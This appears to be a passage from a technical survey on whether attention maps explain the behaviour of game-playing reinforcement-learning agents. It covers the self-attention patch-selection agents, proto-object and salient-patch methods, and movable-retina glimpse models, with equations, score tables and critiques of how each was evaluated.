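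The central claim, however, is about interpretability, which Pham and Cangelosi judged by eye. They note that no standard benchmark exists and describe their conclusion as intuitive. They compared their masks with frames from the 2019 agent's videos and found their masks clear and accurate in all 57 games, whether or not the agent played well. They did not ask other people to rate the masks or change the image to test whether the agent's actions followed the mask. For a few games, including Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge, they had to repeat the training because an agent that had settled into doing nothing produced a blurred mask.

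By the same method they found some of the 2019 agent's maps close to random even where it had learned to play. Their project page, *pay attention to windows*, lists four such games with the agent's scores: Boxing (743.6%), Crazy Climber (643.9%), Ice Hockey (64.1%) and Chopper Command (12.3%). Chopper Command is a poor example, because an agent at 12.3% has learned very little and there may be nothing for its map to show. Boxing and Crazy Climber are harder to dismiss, because the agent played far above human level while attending to places that made no sense to the people watching. That could mean that the maps are misaligned or that the agent relied on something unexpected, and we can't tell which by looking at the maps.

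A mask that clearly picks out objects may still not show what the policy depends on. In another experiment, Pham and Cangelosi took an agent trained on the game Krull and ran it on a different game, Hero, and vice versa. The mask still picked out recognisable objects, which they take as a sign that it remains reliable on unfamiliar input. But an agent trained only on Krull has had no chance to learn what matters in Hero, so its mask may be responding to whatever stands out from the background.

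## Agents that keep only a few image patches

With soft attention, even a cell that looks black on the map passes a little of its content to the decision. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built an agent that prevents this. It cuts the image into 529 patches and keeps only ten. The controller, which chooses the action, receives the positions of those ten patches but not their contents.

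The design imitates inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a demanding task miss things in plain sight. Tang and colleagues hoped that an agent blind to most of the screen would be easier to understand and harder to distract.

### From 529 patches to 20 numbers

The agent first shrinks the frame to 96 × 96 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A window of 7 × 7 pixels slides over the frame 4 pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches overlap by 3 pixels. The window fits in 23 positions in each direction, which gives 23² = 529 patches. Each patch is a list of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. Stacking the lists gives a matrix $X$ with 529 rows and 147 columns.

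Two small learned matrices, $W_k$ and $W_q$, turn each patch into a key and a query of four numbers each. In the agent of Mott and colleagues, the queries came from the agent's memory. Here every patch supplies its own, which is why the method is called self-attention. The agent compares every key with every query:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^{\top}}{\sqrt{147}}\right).$$

The softmax works on each of the 529 rows separately, so every row sums to 1. Tang and colleagues describe this as an election. Row $i$ shows how patch $i$ divides a single vote among all the patches, including itself, and the sum of column $j$ is the total that patch $j$ receives:

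$$v_j = \sum_{i=1}^{529} A_{ij}.$$

The agent takes the ten patches with the highest totals and looks up the row and column of each patch's centre, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The controller, an LSTM with 16 units, combines these 20 numbers with its memory and outputs the action. The agent does not use $A$ to average the contents of the patches, as ordinary self-attention would.

For a small example, suppose a racing game's image has only three patches: grass, a stretch of road edge, and a red-and-white marker at a bend. If the exponentiated scores are those on the left, dividing each row by its sum gives the votes on the right:

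$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 1 & 8 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first row, the grass patch gives a weight of 0.1 to itself, 0.3 to the road edge and 0.6 to the marker. Adding up the columns gives totals of 0.4 for the grass, 0.8 for the road edge and 1.8 for the marker. An agent that keeps two patches would keep the marker and the road edge and drop the grass, although the weights in the grass patch's row still count towards the totals. If the marker is at (0.2, 0.7) and the road edge at (0.5, 0.4), the controller receives the numbers 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

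Those four numbers don't identify the first patch as a marker. The arrangement works because the voting and the controller train together, so the controller can learn to rely on the voting to pick the same sort of thing each time.

The voting has no information about position. Two patches with identical pixels have identical queries, so they receive the same number of votes wherever they are. The controller also sends nothing back to the voting. In the web edition of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020), Tang, Nguyen and Ha call this a bottom-up form of attention. The agent therefore cannot learn to ignore something based on where it is or whether it was irrelevant a moment ago.

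### Why the agent evolves

Like other forms of hard attention, the top-ten selection gives gradient descent no useful signal. A small change to $W_k$ usually leaves the same ten patches selected, so the controller receives exactly the same 20 numbers. The controller never receives the contents of the patches, so gradients can't reach the voting step through them either.

Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs only the final score of each game. It draws 256 sets of parameters at random around its current best guess, plays 16 games with each set and averages the scores. It then moves the guess towards the sets that scored best and adjusts the random spread, searching more widely in directions that have improved scores and more narrowly when it seems close to a good solution.

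CMA-ES tracks how each parameter should vary with every other. The agent has 592 parameters for the keys, 592 for the queries and 2,483 for the controller, or 3,667 in total, which makes about 6.7 million pairs. A network with 4.7 million parameters would have about 11 trillion. Evolution makes the top-ten selection possible, and that selection leads to a network small enough for CMA-ES to be practical.

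Training still takes a lot of play. Each generation in the racing game requires 256 × 16 = 4,096 races, and Tang and colleagues report reaching the target score within 1,000 generations, or about four million races.

### Scores on two games

CarRacing shows a car from above on a randomly generated loop of track. The agent steers, accelerates and brakes. The track's tiles are worth 1,000 points in total, and the agent earns each tile's share by reaching it. It loses 0.1 points per step, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. An agent that covers the whole track in 860 steps, for example, scores 914 points.

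In DoomTakeCover, the agent stands in a room facing monsters that throw fireballs, and it can move left, move right or stay still. It earns one point for every step it survives, up to 2,100.

The table gives averages and standard deviations over 100 games. World Model is an earlier agent that learns to compress and predict the frames it sees. The genetic algorithm and its successor, Deep Innovation Protection, evolve World Model's architecture. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard gradient-based method.

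| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that counts as solved | | 900 | 750 |
| World Model | 4,733,485 | 906 ± 21 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4,733,485 | 903 ± 73 | |
| Deep Innovation Protection | 4,733,485 | | 824 ± 492 |
| PPO | 445,955 | 865 ± 159 | |
| Ten-patch agent | 3,667 | 914 ± 15 | 1,125 ± 589 |

Tang and colleagues claim that their agent has at least 1,000 times fewer parameters than existing methods. This is true of World Model and related methods, but PPO has only about 120 times as many parameters as their agent. Their agent's lead over World Model in DoomTakeCover is well within the noise. The table does show that 20 numbers per frame are enough to play both games about as well as agents that receive the whole image.

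Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, ran a larger CarRacing test, with 2 million trials each for the ten-patch agent and World Model. The average scores were almost the same, at 903 and 899, but the ten-patch agent scored 150 or less about 2.5 times in 100,000, compared with about 0.95 times for World Model. A hundred games would be very unlikely to reveal failures this rare. The ten-patch agent's worst failures fell into two distinct groups, while World Model's formed one. Both agents' failures were associated with abrupt changes in the shape of the track.

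### What the patches covered

In CarRacing, most of the ten patches lay along the road's borders, and they moved to the bend ahead before the car turned. They were mostly on the left, which makes sense because the car always drives anticlockwise. In DoomTakeCover, the patches covered the fireballs and monsters, and also the wall when the player neared a corner.

Tang and colleagues also sorted patches from 20 games by the votes they received. The patches with the most votes showed fire or the red-and-white markers at bends. Those around the top 5% showed road borders and wall texture. Patches with almost no votes were mostly featureless, such as open grass. Sorting patches this way is more systematic than picking out a few good frames, and it shows that the votes depend on what the patches contain, even though the controller never receives that content.

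It is harder to explain why the DoomTakeCover agent regularly placed patches on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the portrait of the player's face. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses these patches as reference points for judging the distance to fireballs. That seems doubtful, since the portrait never moves and the controller already receives the absolute position of every patch. The agent may instead put spare patches there because it has to choose ten even when only two fireballs are in view, and patches on a fixed object at least don't add misleading movement. Nobody has tested either explanation.

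### Changing the scenery

If the agent ignores most of the screen, changes to the ignored parts should not affect it. Tang and colleagues ran the trained agents, without further training, for 100 games in each of six altered scenes. In CarRacing, they randomly shifted the colours of the road and the grass, covered the sides of the screen with black bars, or added a red blob near the car.

| CarRacing | Original | New colours | Black bars | Red blob |
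|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |
| Ten-patch agent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |

The researchers modified DoomTakeCover by raising the walls, changing the floor texture, or adding a blue sign with text at the top of the screen.

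| DoomTakeCover | Original | Higher walls | New floor | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Model | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 | 218 ± 69 | 240 ± 63 |
| Ten-patch agent | 1,125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 | 1,120 ± 613 | 1,035 ± 627 |

The ten-patch agent lost at most 17% of its score, while World Model lost about three quarters in every version of DoomTakeCover. Tang and colleagues think this is because World Model learns to reconstruct the entire image, so the controller's input includes details that don't matter for the task. Their summary that the baselines fail is too strong, though, because with the red blob the genetic algorithm lost 3% of its score and PPO lost about 1%.

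These results support the exclusion claim only indirectly, since they show that scores stayed steady but not that the agent's actions were unchanged. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because no baseline is the same agent without the top-ten selection. The ten-patch agent differs from all the baselines in size, and from PPO and World Model in how its perception was trained.

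The results also depend on the choice of test scenes. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes were "catered to attention-based methods" and that they never altered the objects the agent attends to. The new colours come closest to doing so, since they change the pixels inside patches on the road edge. But the controller receives only the positions of the selected patches, so the new colours affect it only if they change which patches are selected.

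### A fake lane, a cat and a screen of noise

The agent did much worse when something new on the screen attracted votes. Tang and colleagues drew a second lane beside the real one and changed the amount of blue in its colour. The patches moved to the fake lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with a video of cats, the patches settled on a cat's white belly and the car stopped. The same thing happened with a video of a fighting game, where the patches followed the fighters.

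In these cases the map is useful, because someone who sees the car stop with all the patches on the cat has a good idea of what went wrong. Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe the patches as a powerful tool for analysing and debugging an agent, which seems fair here. The design probably caused the failure, because the voting depends only on appearance and cannot rule out a cat for being off the road.

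The result with random noise is stranger. When Tang and colleagues replaced the grass with random coloured pixels, the trained agent averaged −58, which is roughly what a car would earn by covering 4% of the track and then standing still until time ran out. They then trained new agents from scratch in the noisy scene, expecting that these might learn to attend to the road. They never did. All of their patches fell on the noise, yet the agents still drove:

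| Patches kept | Score on the noise background |
|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 |

The standard deviations are large, but even 452 points means that the car covered at least 45% of the track on average.

In the web edition, Tang and Ha write that the controller appears to have learned to avoid the patches, and that it seems to estimate the lane's position from how many fall on the left and right of the screen. If seven of the ten patches are on the left and three on the right, there is probably more noise on the left, so the road must lie to the right. This would also explain why the score rises with the number of patches, since 20 patches outline a gap better than five do. This interpretation comes from watching the agent drive, but it fits the results well.

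Tang and colleagues reduced the number of patches to five to force the agent to concentrate on what matters, but it still attended only to noise and drove worse.

The attention map in this experiment is accurate, because the ten positions it shows are all that the controller receives from the current frame. The useful information is in the gap between the patches, so anyone who assumes that a bright patch marks something that interests the agent would wrongly conclude that it drives by watching static. Even a readable map can make no sense to a person who doesn't know how the controller uses it. The same uncertainty applies to the ordinary agent, but its patches lie on the road edge, where a human driver would look, so people are less likely to question what it does with them.

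Two of the researchers, Tang and Ha, later tried to fix the problem with backgrounds in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021). They tested the ten-patch agent with four new background images, and its average scores ranged from −107 to −56. They then put another attention layer in front of it, designed so that the layer's output stays the same when the pieces of the image are shuffled. The new agent scored 646, 503, 661 and 171 on the four backgrounds, but it scored 801 in the normal scene, compared with 901 for the original agent.

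This repair loses much of what made the original agent interpretable. The first layer uses soft attention to turn 256 image patches into 1,024 codes, each of which can mix information from the whole screen. The hard selection then keeps ten of these codes instead of ten places in the image. Tang and Ha's map of the first layer's soft attention is concentrated on the edges of the road, but it no longer guarantees that the agent ignored everything else.

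### Other games, mazes and photographs

*Hybrid Self-Attention NEAT* (Khamesian and Malek, 2021) keeps the voting but replaces the LSTM with a network whose wiring also evolves. The network starts without hidden units and gains units and connections over the generations. With about 3,000 parameters, the agent beat four other evolutionary methods at Asteroids and Seaquest. But its human-normalised scores on four Atari games were only about 7% to 37%.

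It also failed at CarRacing, which Khamesian and Malek attribute to the lack of a memory unit, since ten positions from one frame don't show how fast the car is moving. The original agent's actions therefore depend on both the selected patches and the information its LSTM carries from earlier frames, which no map of the current frame displays. For interpretability, Khamesian and Malek offer only sample screenshots with the selected patches marked.

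In *Towards Self-Attention Based Visual Navigation in the Real World* (2022), Ruiz-Serra, White and colleagues moved Tang and colleagues' agent into the three-dimensional mazes of DeepMind Lab. The agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal and 1 for each apple it collects on the way. They trained about a dozen variants, each with fewer than 4,000 parameters, and ran selected ones 200 times in each of several mazes.

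Which patches the agents kept depended heavily on the design. Agents that received only colour often chose patches on the boundary between floor and wall, and were distracted by wall patterns and the score display. When the input also included the distance to each surface, agents instead chose patches on apples, the floor and the vertical edges of corners. Agents whose patches did not overlap generalised better to new mazes, perhaps because the patches could not all cluster on one spot. Agents that kept five patches instead of ten scored higher in the training maze but did worse elsewhere. This is a drawback for interpretability, because a map with fewer patches is easier to read.

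Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran photographs through the trained voting and judged by eye that it highlighted features relevant to navigation. For some photographs they raised the number of patches to 80, although the controller had learned to work with ten. These pictures show what the voting responds to, but they cannot explain an action, because the agent took no actions and moved no robot in this test.

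### Choosing patches without the reward

SPIRL (Salient Patch Input RL) chooses which patches to keep without using the game's score, unlike the methods described so far. In *Unsupervised Salient Patch Selection for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Weng (2024) first train a network called a masked autoencoder to fill in missing parts of game frames collected by a randomly acting player. They then use it to reconstruct each 8 × 8 patch from its neighbours alone. A fish or a submarine is harder to predict than plain background, so a large reconstruction error marks a patch as salient.

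SPIRL also varies the number of patches. It ranks the errors and stops adding patches when the next one would contribute less than its proportional share, so it keeps roughly those with above-average error. It passes on an encoding of each patch's contents, not just its position. A Transformer, a network built from self-attention layers, combines these encodings. Gradient descent trains this part because the patch selection no longer has to learn from reward.

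Jiang and Weng wanted agents that learn from little experience, so they allowed only 100,000 steps of play. They compared SPIRL with a version of Rainbow tuned for small amounts of data, and with a variant of their own agent that receives every patch:

| Game | Rainbow | All patches | SPIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 341 | 406 | 670 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,015 | 760 | 904 |
| Seaquest | 396 | 538 | 558 |
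| Battle Zone | 10,602 | 10,628 | 11,980 |

Selecting patches gave a higher average score than using all of them in every game, although the results varied a lot between runs. In Frostbite, SPIRL's standard deviation was larger than its mean. When Rainbow also received the frames that SPIRL had used for pre-training, it overtook SPIRL in Battle Zone with a score of 13,992.

This way of selecting patches can miss objects that matter to the task. In Ms Pacman, the autoencoder treats the pellets that the player has to eat as background, because they sit in a regular pattern along the corridors and a random player leaves most of them in place. Jiang and Weng think this explains the lower score. Hard selection helps here because it shows directly that the policy lacks information it needs.

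The selected patches depend only on the autoencoder, so they would be the same for a given frame whether the agent played well or badly, and they can't be used to infer the policy's preferences. Jiang and Weng therefore draw a second map, which shows how strongly the Transformer weights each selected patch. In Seaquest, this map highlights the submarine, the oxygen bar and nearby enemies, which they say explains why the agent chose to fire. They describe the policy as interpretable "to some extent" and support this with one figure, but they don't change any of the attended patches to test whether the action changes.

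### One region at a time

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, Pinto and Tavares (2025) replaced square patches with proto-objects, which are connected regions of similar colour. A proto-object might be a monster or a whole stretch of grass. Their agent describes each region with 11 numbers, including its colour, position, size and shape. A CarRacing frame has about 13 regions on average, compared with 529 patches. The main version of the agent keeps only one region and passes the two coordinates of its centre to the controller.

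This reduces the network to 1,406 parameters. For a fair comparison, Pinto and Tavares retrained the ten-patch agent with the same reduced training budget. The margins are 95% confidence intervals over 400 games:

| Agent | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 888.7 ± 5.8 | 959 ± 59 |
| One region | 910.4 ± 1.3 | 931 ± 57 |
| Ten regions | | 1,193 ± 75 |

The version with ten regions also had larger keys and queries and a more elaborate image filter, so the extra regions may not account for all of its advantage.

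The map is very simple because it highlights only one region. In CarRacing, the agent attends to the smaller area of grass, which usually lies in the direction the car has to turn. A human driver would probably not watch the grass, but the strategy is easy to understand once someone points it out.

In DoomTakeCover, the one-region agent ignores the fireballs because the colour simplification at the start of its network removes them before the attention stage. The agent attends to the rightmost monster and moves left and right in a steady rhythm. This works because the monsters aim at the player's current position, so a player who keeps moving is hard to hit.

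The one-region and ten-patch agents survive for about equally long, with no statistically significant difference. Pinto and Tavares therefore suggest that the ten-patch agent may also depend mainly on rhythmic movement, and that its controller may not use the fireball positions it receives. If they are right, the most intuitive picture in the original paper, with white squares on the incoming fireballs, shows information that reached the controller but had little effect on its actions.

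The two agents may use different strategies despite their equal scores, and Pinto and Tavares note that their ten-region version seems to react more to fireballs. Neither paper reports a direct test, such as giving the ten-patch controller fireball positions recorded from a different game and checking whether it survives as long.

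## Agents that see through a movable retina

An agent that picks patches by voting has to examine the whole frame before discarding most of it. An agent with a movable retina receives one crop at a time, called a glimpse, and never sees the whole frame at full resolution. From this glimpse and its memory of earlier ones, it chooses an action and where to look next. Its choice of where to look therefore can't carry information about parts of the game it has never seen.

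### Looking as a kind of action

The idea comes from robotics. In *Active Perception* (1988), Bajcsy objected that most work on machine perception analysed passively collected images. "We do not just see, we look," Bajcsy wrote. An active system controls its sensor according to what it has already worked out about the scene.

*Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) traces the practice back to about 1970, when Martin Tenenbaum described a vision system whose computer adjusted the camera to suit each step of recognition. The paper defines an active perceiver as one that has a reason for sensing, which guides what it looks for and how, when and where it looks. Someone watching a game-playing agent with a movable retina can see where the agent looks but has to infer why.

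### The Recurrent Attention Model

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, built a neural network that uses reward to learn where to look. Its glimpse sensor cuts out several square patches centred on the same point of the image. Each patch is twice as wide as the one before, and the sensor shrinks them all to the size of the smallest. For example, patches 6, 12 and 24 pixels wide become three 6 × 6 grids, or 108 numbers, with fine detail at the centre and a blurry view of the surroundings.

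The rest of the model is a loop. If $x_t$ is the frame at step $t$ and $l_{t-1}$ is the point the model chose one step earlier, then

$$g_t = f_g(x_t, l_{t-1}), \qquad h_t = f_h(h_{t-1}, g_t), \qquad l_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f_l(h_t), \sigma^2\big).$$

The glimpse network $f_g$ combines the patches with the gaze coordinates, which record where the glimpse came from. The recurrent memory $f_h$ adds the result to the information it kept from earlier glimpses. The location network $f_l$ turns the memory into a pair of coordinates, and the model draws its next gaze point from a normal distribution centered on them. An action network reads the same memory and gives the probability of each action. The model chooses its gaze point before each frame arrives, so it can't shift its gaze to a new object until the next step.

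Cutting a patch out at a randomly drawn point blocks gradient descent, much as keeping the top ten patches does. Mnih and colleagues trained the location network with REINFORCE, which learns where to look by trial and error, as other agents learn their actions:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t} \big(R_t - b_t\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid s_{1:t}).$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change that one game makes to the network's weights, $u_t$ is the choice made at step $t$ (a look or an action), $s_{1:t}$ is everything the model has seen and done so far, $R_t$ is the reward that followed, and $b_t$ is the value estimate. Subtracting $b_t$ makes the updates less noisy.

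For example, suppose the location network proposes a horizontal position of 0.2, the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model looks at 0.3. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the proposed position is $(0.3 - 0.2)/0.1^2 = 10$. If the game ends with a reward of 1 when the model predicted 0.6, the update is proportional to $10 \times 0.4 = 4$, and the network will propose a point further to the right next time. If the reward is 0, the update is proportional to $10 \times (-0.6) = -6$, and the proposal moves to the left. The method does not determine whether looking at 0.3 helped. It relies on the fact that, over many games, helpful looks precede good results more often than unhelpful ones do.

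Most of the experiments tested recognition of handwritten digits. With a retina of a single 8 × 8 patch, too small to hold a whole digit, the model misread 1.29% of digits after six glimpses, compared with 1.35% for an ordinary network that received the full image. On 100 × 100 images containing a digit among eight fragments of other digits, the model's error after eight glimpses was 10.83%, compared with 16.51% for a convolutional network.

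### Catch

Mnih and colleagues also trained the model to play a small game called Catch, which made it an early example of an agent that learned both to look and to act. A one-pixel ball falls from the top of a 24 × 24 screen and bounces off the sides. The agent moves a two-pixel paddle along the bottom and receives a reward of 1 if it catches the ball and 0 if it misses.

The retina had three patches, 6, 12 and 24 pixels wide. The widest was as large as the screen, but each of its values covered a block of 4 × 4 pixels, too coarse to locate the ball accurately enough for a paddle two pixels wide. To locate the ball exactly, the agent had to get it into the sharp 6-pixel patch at the retina's center, which covered about 6% of the screen.

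The best agent caught the ball about 85% of the time. A video shows it tracking the ball near the bottom of the screen, where the ball's exact column starts to matter. The agent learned to do this from the reward for catching alone. But Mnih and colleagues report no agent that played Catch with a fixed or random gaze, so it is unclear how many catches depended on the tracking.

### The Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic

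*Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Querido, Sardinha and Melo, 2023) uses this kind of retina in Pong, Space Invaders and CarRacing. Its agent, the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic, learns both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic).

The agent cuts nested patches out of the frame and shrinks them to the size of the smallest, as the earlier model does. If a patch would extend past the frame, the agent slides it back inside, which worked better than filling the gap with a constant value. Convolutional layers then turn the patches into a list of features, $k_t$, which goes to two separate networks.

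The action network has its own LSTM memory and outputs the action and the value estimate. It receives only $k_t$, so it gets no direct information about where on the screen the glimpse came from. The location network has a second LSTM memory and receives $k_t$ and the coordinates of the current gaze. It outputs the centre of a truncated normal distribution (a normal distribution cut off at the limits of the allowed range), from which the agent draws its next gaze point. Querido and colleagues found that the agent performed best with these separate inputs.

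The separation makes the gaze harder to interpret. In the 2014 model, one memory produces both the gaze and the action. Here, the memory that controls the gaze affects the action only through the glimpses it selects.

The distribution has a fixed variance of 0.1, and the network's output lies between −1 and 1. If that range spans the frame, one standard deviation is about 25 pixels across and 33 pixels down on an Atari screen. The gaze would therefore move over a fair part of the screen even if the network output the same point at every step.

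### One objective for looking and acting

Querido and colleagues replaced REINFORCE with PPO, which limits how far a policy can change in one update. It compares the probability of a choice under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and calls the ratio $r_t$. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ measures how much better things went than the value estimate predicted. PPO maximises

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

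where clipping forces the ratio to stay between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose the advantage is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Making the choice 10% more probable gives a score of 2.2. Making it 30% more probable gives 2.4 instead of 2.6, and any further increase still gives 2.4, so training has no reason to go beyond 20% in a single update.

The agent has two policies, one for actions ($a$) and one for gaze ($g$), and trains both with a single objective:

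$$L_t = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[L_t^{\mathrm{CLIP}_a} + L_t^{\mathrm{CLIP}_g} - \alpha L_t^{\mathrm{VF}} + \beta B[\pi_a]\Big].$$

The term $L^{\mathrm{VF}}$ is the squared error of the value estimate, and $B$ is a bonus for keeping the choice of action unpredictable, which encourages the agent to explore. The gaze gets no such bonus because adding one didn't seem to help.

Both policies learn from the same advantage, so if the agent makes a good move while looking somewhere useless, the update makes both the move and the look more probable. This averages out over many games if looking in the right place improves the score. In a game where gaze has little effect on the score, the objective hardly favours one place to look over another.

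### How much of the screen a glimpse covers

An Atari frame has 210 × 160 = 33,600 pixels. The agent's best glimpse for the Atari games has three patches, each 40 × 40 after shrinking, or 3 × 1,600 = 4,800 numbers, which is 86% fewer. Before shrinking, the patches cover much more than 14% of the screen.

| Patch | Area on the screen | Share of the screen | Screen pixels per number |
|---|---|---|---|
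| Inner | 40 × 40 | 4.8% | 1 |
| Middle | 80 × 80 | 19.0% | 4 |
| Outer | 160 × 160 | 76.2% | 16 |

The outer patch is as wide as the screen, so it can't move sideways. It can slide up and down by 50 pixels, and it misses only a total of 50 rows at the top and bottom of the frame. It is as large as the entire image that Greydanus and colleagues gave their Pong agent after cropping the margins.

The glimpse therefore guarantees only that the 24% of the screen outside the outer patch can't affect the action, except through memory if the agent saw it earlier. The policy receives everything else, most of it at a quarter of the original resolution in each direction. The agent gets a blurry picture of most of the screen, so a gaze marker that suggests it is looking at one small spot is misleading.

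### Scores by number of patches

Querido and colleagues compared their agent with two PPO agents that receive the full frame. One takes the last four frames together, and the other takes one frame at a time and has an LSTM. The last row of the table is for a PPO agent with an LSTM and a retina that moves at random. The scores are averages and standard deviations over three training runs, with 100 test games each. A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21.

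| Agent | Pong | Space Invaders | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, full frame | 20.83 ± 0.13 | 2,222 ± 201 | 824 ± 8 |
| PPO with LSTM, full frame | 19.85 ± 0.39 | 813 ± 112 | 660 ± 24 |
| One patch | 6.95 ± 10.89 | 607 ± 288 | 660 ± 69 |
| Two patches | 6.64 ± 21.14 | 341 ± 26 | 641 ± 57 |
| Three patches | 19.82 ± 0.88 | 544 ± 167 | 564 ± 56 |
| Four patches | −15.77 ± 4.82 | 378 ± 29 | |
| Random gaze | −20.16 ± 0.11 | 467 ± 51 | 590 ± 13 |

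Each row for the glimpse agent shows the best patch size for that number of patches. In the Atari games, the smallest patch is 160, 80, 40 or 20 pixels wide. In CarRacing, whose frames are only 96 × 96, it is 96, 40 or 20 pixels wide. The one-patch agent in CarRacing uses the 96-pixel patch, so it sees the whole frame and doesn't need to move its gaze.

Querido and colleagues conclude that their agent matches PPO with an LSTM in Pong, using three patches, and in CarRacing, using two. In Space Invaders it scores 33% lower than PPO with an LSTM. The comparison is fair in that both agents use an LSTM, but PPO with an LSTM is a weak baseline, since ordinary PPO scores more than twice as much as any of the other agents in Space Invaders.

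In the appendix, Querido and colleagues report results for 30 combinations of patch number and size in Pong. Only three had a positive average score, and in all three the widest patch spanned the full 160 pixels. An agent with a single patch 150 pixels wide, which showed it two thirds of the screen at full resolution, averaged −19.32, losing almost every point. Two patches with an inner width of 70 pixels averaged −6.99 with a standard deviation of 22.80, which suggests that one run in three succeeded. With narrower views than that, the agent did not learn to win by moving its gaze.

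An agent can play Pong well without seeing the whole court at once. Gilmour, Plotkin and Smith (2021), in *An Approach to Partial Observability in Games*, trained an agent that sees one third of the screen at a time, with the rest blacked out, and it reached the maximum score. That agent had only three places to look, while the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic has to learn very noisy continuous coordinates. The difficulty may be learning where to look rather than playing with a partial view.

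### The random-gaze control

The random-gaze agent tests whether it matters where the retina points. It used the glimpse size that worked best for the learned gaze (three patches in the Atari games and two in CarRacing), but looked at random points throughout training and testing.

The agent with random gaze lost almost every point in Pong, averaging −20.16 against 19.82 for learned gaze. It scored 467 against 544 in Space Invaders and 590 against 641 in CarRacing, and both of these gaps are smaller than the standard deviation of the learned-gaze agent's scores. In Space Invaders, random gaze with three patches even beat learned gaze with two or four. Querido and colleagues explain that Space Invaders and CarRacing offer many useful places to look, whereas a Pong agent has to track the ball and both paddles.

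In Space Invaders and CarRacing, an agent plays nearly as well wherever it looks, so its gaze point is weak evidence of why it acted, even though the glimpse is all it sees of the current frame. If an agent looks at an enemy and then fires, concluding that it looked there because the enemy mattered to the decision assumes that looking elsewhere would have led to worse play. Otherwise, training would have given the agent no incentive to look at the enemy.

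One might object that the random-gaze agent is a different agent. It learned from the start to cope with random views, and an agent that grew up with a learned gaze might depend on it heavily. Evidence from image recognition supports this objection. Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, trained a descendant of the Recurrent Attention Model to recognise objects in photographs from four glimpses, and compared several ways of choosing the glimpses:

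| Trained with | Tested with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random gaze | Random gaze | 63.7% |
| Random gaze | Fixed triangle of points | 65.0% |
| Random gaze | Gaze of the other model | 66.3% |
| Learned gaze | Random gaze | 63.3% |
| Learned gaze | Fixed triangle of points | 65.3% |
| Learned gaze | Its own gaze | 68.5% |

When Hassler and colleagues made the model with a learned gaze look at random, it lost 5.2 percentage points and ended up slightly below the model trained with a random gaze. Its network had adapted to the views that its own gaze provided. The same could be true of the Space Invaders agent, but Querido and colleagues did not test this by replacing the trained agent's gaze with random points and measuring how far the score fell. Their control shows that playing the game doesn't require a well-chosen gaze, so the gaze is a poor guide to the agent's reasons, but it doesn't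 show how much the trained agent relies on its own gaze.

The table also shows why a fixed pattern is a useful control. The model trained with random gaze gained 1.3 points when its glimpses were spread over a triangle regardless of the image's content, half of what it gained from the other model's learned gaze.

A fixed-gaze baseline would have been especially useful in Pong. The random-gaze agent differs from the learned one both in where it looks on average and in how much its view jumps between frames. Jumping makes it hard to judge the ball's speed, particularly for an action network that doesn't know where its glimpse came from. An agent that stared at the middle of the screen would have a much steadier view without choosing where to look. If it also scored close to 20, the 40-point gap would reflect the benefit of holding still rather than of looking in the right place.

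### Where the agents looked

Querido and colleagues plotted how often their best agents chose each point during an episode. In Pong, the chosen points clustered slightly above the centre of the screen and thinned out with distance. The central patch usually contained neither paddle, so the agent evidently located both from the blurry outer patches. Querido and colleagues think a person would look at the ball and their own paddle.

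In Space Invaders, the points also clustered near the centre. Querido and colleagues judged this gaze to be much closer to a person's, because the lower rows of enemies are there and a player needs to destroy those first. But the pattern is almost the same in Pong, where it has nothing to do with enemies, and random gaze does nearly as well in Space Invaders. The simpler explanation, that a retina in the centre covers the most screen area, seems more likely.

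In CarRacing, the gaze points formed a round cluster early in training, as in the other games. Later they spread over much of the image and ended up inside a region with fairly sharp borders that did not match the edges of the frame. The best agent's gaze points followed this pattern, and Querido and colleagues write that they can't explain it.

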